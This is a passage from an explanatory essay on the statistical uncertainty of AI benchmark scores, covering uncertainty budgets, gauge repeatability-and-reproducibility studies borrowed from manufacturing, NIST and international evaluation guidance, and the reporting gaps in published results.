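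*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests in which agents call software tools, provides data for the repeatability line of a data sheet. In 23 runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, which makes the repeatability limit about 15 points. Part of the scatter comes from the judge, which writes a new list of key points for each task in every run before marking the result.

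That standard deviation is suspiciously large. With an average score of 69.4% on 95 tasks, it should be at most 4.7 points if the task results are independent. Chance could explain some of the excess, but something probably affected whole runs at once, such as a fault in an outside tool.

### The uncertainty of a score of 80%

Metrologists combine figures like these in an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of error and its size. For the score of 80%, run-to-run noise contributes a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the choice of items contributes 1.5. The harness contributes another 1.5, which is an assumption. If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

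√(1.0² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = √5.5 = 2.3 points

Two standard deviations either side gives a result of 80% ± 4.7 points.

The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If she wants only what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, she leaves out the item line and the error bar is ±3.6 points. If she wants the accuracy on these 500 questions through this harness, only the run-to-run noise remains and the error bar is ±2.0 points. All three error bars are correct for the same score, so the sheet has to state which one it gives.

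A budget also shows where extra runs would help. Four runs through one harness reduce the uncertainty from 4.7 points to 4.4, while one run through each of four harnesses reduces it to 3.5. The second plan makes sense only if the four harnesses measure the same thing.

When an evaluator compares two models, some of the errors cancel. Suppose the harness's 1.5-point error combines a 1.2-point effect shared by all models with a 0.9-point effect specific to each model (1.2² + 0.9² = 1.5²). Testing both models through the same harness cancels the shared effect. Using the same items, as in Miller's paired comparison, cancels half the item-sampling variance if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5. Run-to-run noise does not cancel. The table gives the variances in squared points.

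| Source | One score | Difference, separate items and harnesses | Difference, same items and harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Choice of items | 2.25 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| Harness | 2.25 | 4.50 | 1.62 |
| Total | 5.50 | 11.00 | 5.87 |
| Two standard deviations | 4.7 points | 6.6 points | 4.8 points |

The 4.0-point resolution on the data sheet excludes the effect of the harness, so it applies only to comparisons of two models in that harness. A more general claim requires a lead of nearly 5 points. The split between 1.2 and 0.9 is invented, and the real split can't be estimated from the eight harness runs on the sheet because they all use the same model. Estimating it would require running several models through several harnesses.

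### A test from the car industry

Factories use gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) to decide whether a measuring system is good enough. According to *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011), General Motors developed it in the 1960s, and the Automotive Industry Action Group took it over in 1989.

The factory picks parts at random from across the whole range of sizes it produces, and several operators measure each part several times, as the documentation for the statistics program JMP explains. A common design has ten parts, two or three operators and two or three trials, according to alignmfg.co, a manufacturing website. The analysis separates the spread due to measurement from the real spread between parts. The main result is

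share = measurement spread/total spread

where both spreads are standard deviations. In an example from SPC for Excel's *Three Ways to Analyze a Gage RR*, the measurement spread is 0.306 and the spread between parts is 1.104. The total is √(0.306² + 1.104²), or 1.146, so the share is 27%. The parts' own share is 96%. The two don't add up to 100% because standard deviations combine as squares.

The testing-machine maker Instron gives AIAG's customary limits as 10% and 30%. A system below 10% is generally acceptable, and one above 30% is unacceptable. In between, the decision depends on how important the measurement is and how much a better device or a wrong decision would cost. These limits are stricter than they sound, because 30% of the standard deviation is only 9% of the variance.

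For a benchmark, the models are the parts, the harnesses are the operators and the runs are the trials. A full study with ten models, three harnesses and three trials would take 90 runs, but the uncertainty budget gives a rough answer without one. If the top models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the share is

√5.5/√(5.5 + 1.5²) = 84%

and the benchmark fails badly. This is slightly unfair, because it includes errors that cancel when all the models take the same items through the same harness. Removing them lowers the share to 75%, which still fails.

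The result depends as much on the models as on the benchmark. With the same uncertainty of 2.3 points, the benchmark would meet the 30% limit if the models' true scores had a standard deviation of at least 7.5 points. For a mixture of old and new models with a standard deviation of 20 points, the share would be 12%. In factories too, choosing nearly identical parts makes a measuring system look worse, as alignmfg.co warns. But a customer choosing among the top models needs the benchmark to separate them, so the failing grade is the relevant one for her.

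Some engineers object to the limits. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018) says that a share of 32% does not automatically make a system unacceptable. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* compares AIAG's limits with Wheeler's less strict scheme, which uses the proportion of the observed variance that comes from real differences. The benchmark's proportion is 2.25/7.75, or 0.29, so it falls in the third of Wheeler's four classes. With a gauge in that class, engineers who apply several statistical tests can still detect a shift of three standard deviations in a production process within ten samples at least 92% of the time. By analogy, a benchmark that can't rank the top five models may still be good enough to show that models have improved over a year.

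The approach has begun to reach AI evaluation. Zhu and Zhang cite the industry's manual in their preregistered audit of a judge model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* gives figures that can be compared with the factory limits. Two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and measurement error made up 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1 mini's scores and 42% in GPT-4o mini's. On the factory scale, which uses the square roots of these shares, the figures are 48% and 65%, so both judges would fail.

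### Which lines current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the draft and is meant for independent testers. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK.

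The network's document covers the top of the data sheet well. It recommends that testers define what they are measuring before they start, and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. It also recommends running several trials per item, using a power analysis to choose the number of items, and reporting standard errors or confidence intervals. It doesn't say how many trials are enough. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers run each task five times. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests adding runs until the average and spread stabilize.

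The harness line is weaker. According to Princeton's comment, the draft names two sources of variation that add together: the randomness in a model's replies and the choice of test items. These are the first two lines of the uncertainty budget. The draft also warns that prompt format and the test environment may add variation that the statistical analysis leaves out, so an evaluator could follow the guidance and still publish an error bar of ±3.6 points where the full budget gives ±4.7. The network's document has no advice on the order of answer options or on carry-over.

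One piece of the network's advice would make the resolution worse. It suggests tuning prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and reporting the score on the other 20% to 30%, so that the same questions aren't used for both. On the 500-question benchmark, that could leave 100 for the score. The combined error from runs and items would then rise from 1.8 points to 4.0, and the full uncertainty from ±4.7 to about ±8.5. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a large benchmark doesn't need such a big tuning set. For 500 items, it would be better to tune on 100 and report the score on the other 400.

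*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for people who build benchmarks. These include stating the lowest and highest possible scores and how well random guessing and people do, which help show the benchmark's usable range. Others cover sensitivity to changes in the input, statistical significance and continued maintenance. Most of the 24 benchmarks assessed in the paper didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate.

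*BetterBench* also recommends designing benchmarks to detect a 1% improvement reliably, though this isn't one of the scored criteria. Detecting a 1-point difference in 80% of attempts would take about 16,500 items, assuming the same mix of items as in the 500-item example, one run per model and a correlation of 0.5 between the models.

### Which lines published results fill

Published results include far less information than a data sheet would. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported a result, the outside testers provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided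 0.0%.

The zero may be too low, because the settings come from a shared database. A temperature that a developer printed in a long model report could count as missing if nobody had entered it. Another finding, which doesn't depend on the settings, is that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs only one party had reported a result, so nearly all of them have no second score to check reproducibility against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time.

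Papers that introduce benchmarks have similar gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each describes its evaluation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, and they couldn't tell which to cite. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that would stay valid after an update. One person scored the papers in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but complete absences are harder to misjudge.

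Some evaluators do better. The US and UK government institutes report 95% confidence intervals in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ARC Prize publishes scores from two harnesses, which partly fills in the reproducibility line of a data sheet for its benchmark.

### Cost, false precision and short-lived models

Running a benchmark 32 times costs little for multiple-choice questions but a lot for agents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the cost of one full run of a benchmark such as SWE-bench at thousands of dollars per model, so the 32 runs for a complete data sheet could cost $100,000. The network's document doesn't specify which practices testers with small budgets should put first.

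With money for only five runs, an evaluator could reasonably do two on the main harness and one on each of three others, because differences between harnesses can only be measured by running them. One run is enough to estimate the combined error from runs and items. For a score of 80% on 500 items, that error is √(0.80 × 0.20/500), or 1.8 points, however it divides between the two. Repeated runs are needed only to separate them, and an evaluator can start with an estimate from other people's results. In the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues, lasting differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in single results, depending on the model. For the same score of 80% on 500 items, that would put run-to-run noise between 0.4 and 1.1 points.

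The second objection is that a sheet full of numbers looks more certain than it is. Five harnesses, like Messing's four prompts, are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. A measured spread of 1.5 points would at best place the true one between 0.9 and 4.3, so the uncertainty of ±4.7 points could be anywhere from ±4.0 to ±9.3. Grynets and colleagues withheld the figures from their first test runs because readers tend to quote a number in a report as a fact about the model.

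Withholding figures is sensible for early trials, but a published score of 80% with no error bar implies even more precision than 80% ± 4.7. It is better to round the error to ±5 and mark which lines of the data sheet are measured and which are assumed. Evaluators can also group models instead of ranking them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers, because the error from its judge alone is about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

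The hardest objection to answer is that models change too fast for a data sheet to keep up. Five models in turn held the record on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness between March and November 2026. The definition of the measurand, the answer key and the difficulty of the items carry over to a new model, but repeatability, order sensitivity and the model-specific part of the harness effect do not. Measuring those three takes 21 of the 32 runs. An evaluator could measure them fully for a few models and use the results as estimates for similar ones, but the ARC-AGI-3 and scaffold results show that harness effects can differ greatly even between leading models.

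A company can also replace a hosted model while the evaluator is still testing it, which would mix results from two models in one sheet. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of every run for this reason. The evaluator can check for this without extra runs by doing five of the ten repeatability runs at the start and five at the end. If nothing has changed, the two averages should differ by no more than about 1.3 points in 95% of cases. A larger gap would be a reason to start again, though a smaller change in the model could still go unnoticed.
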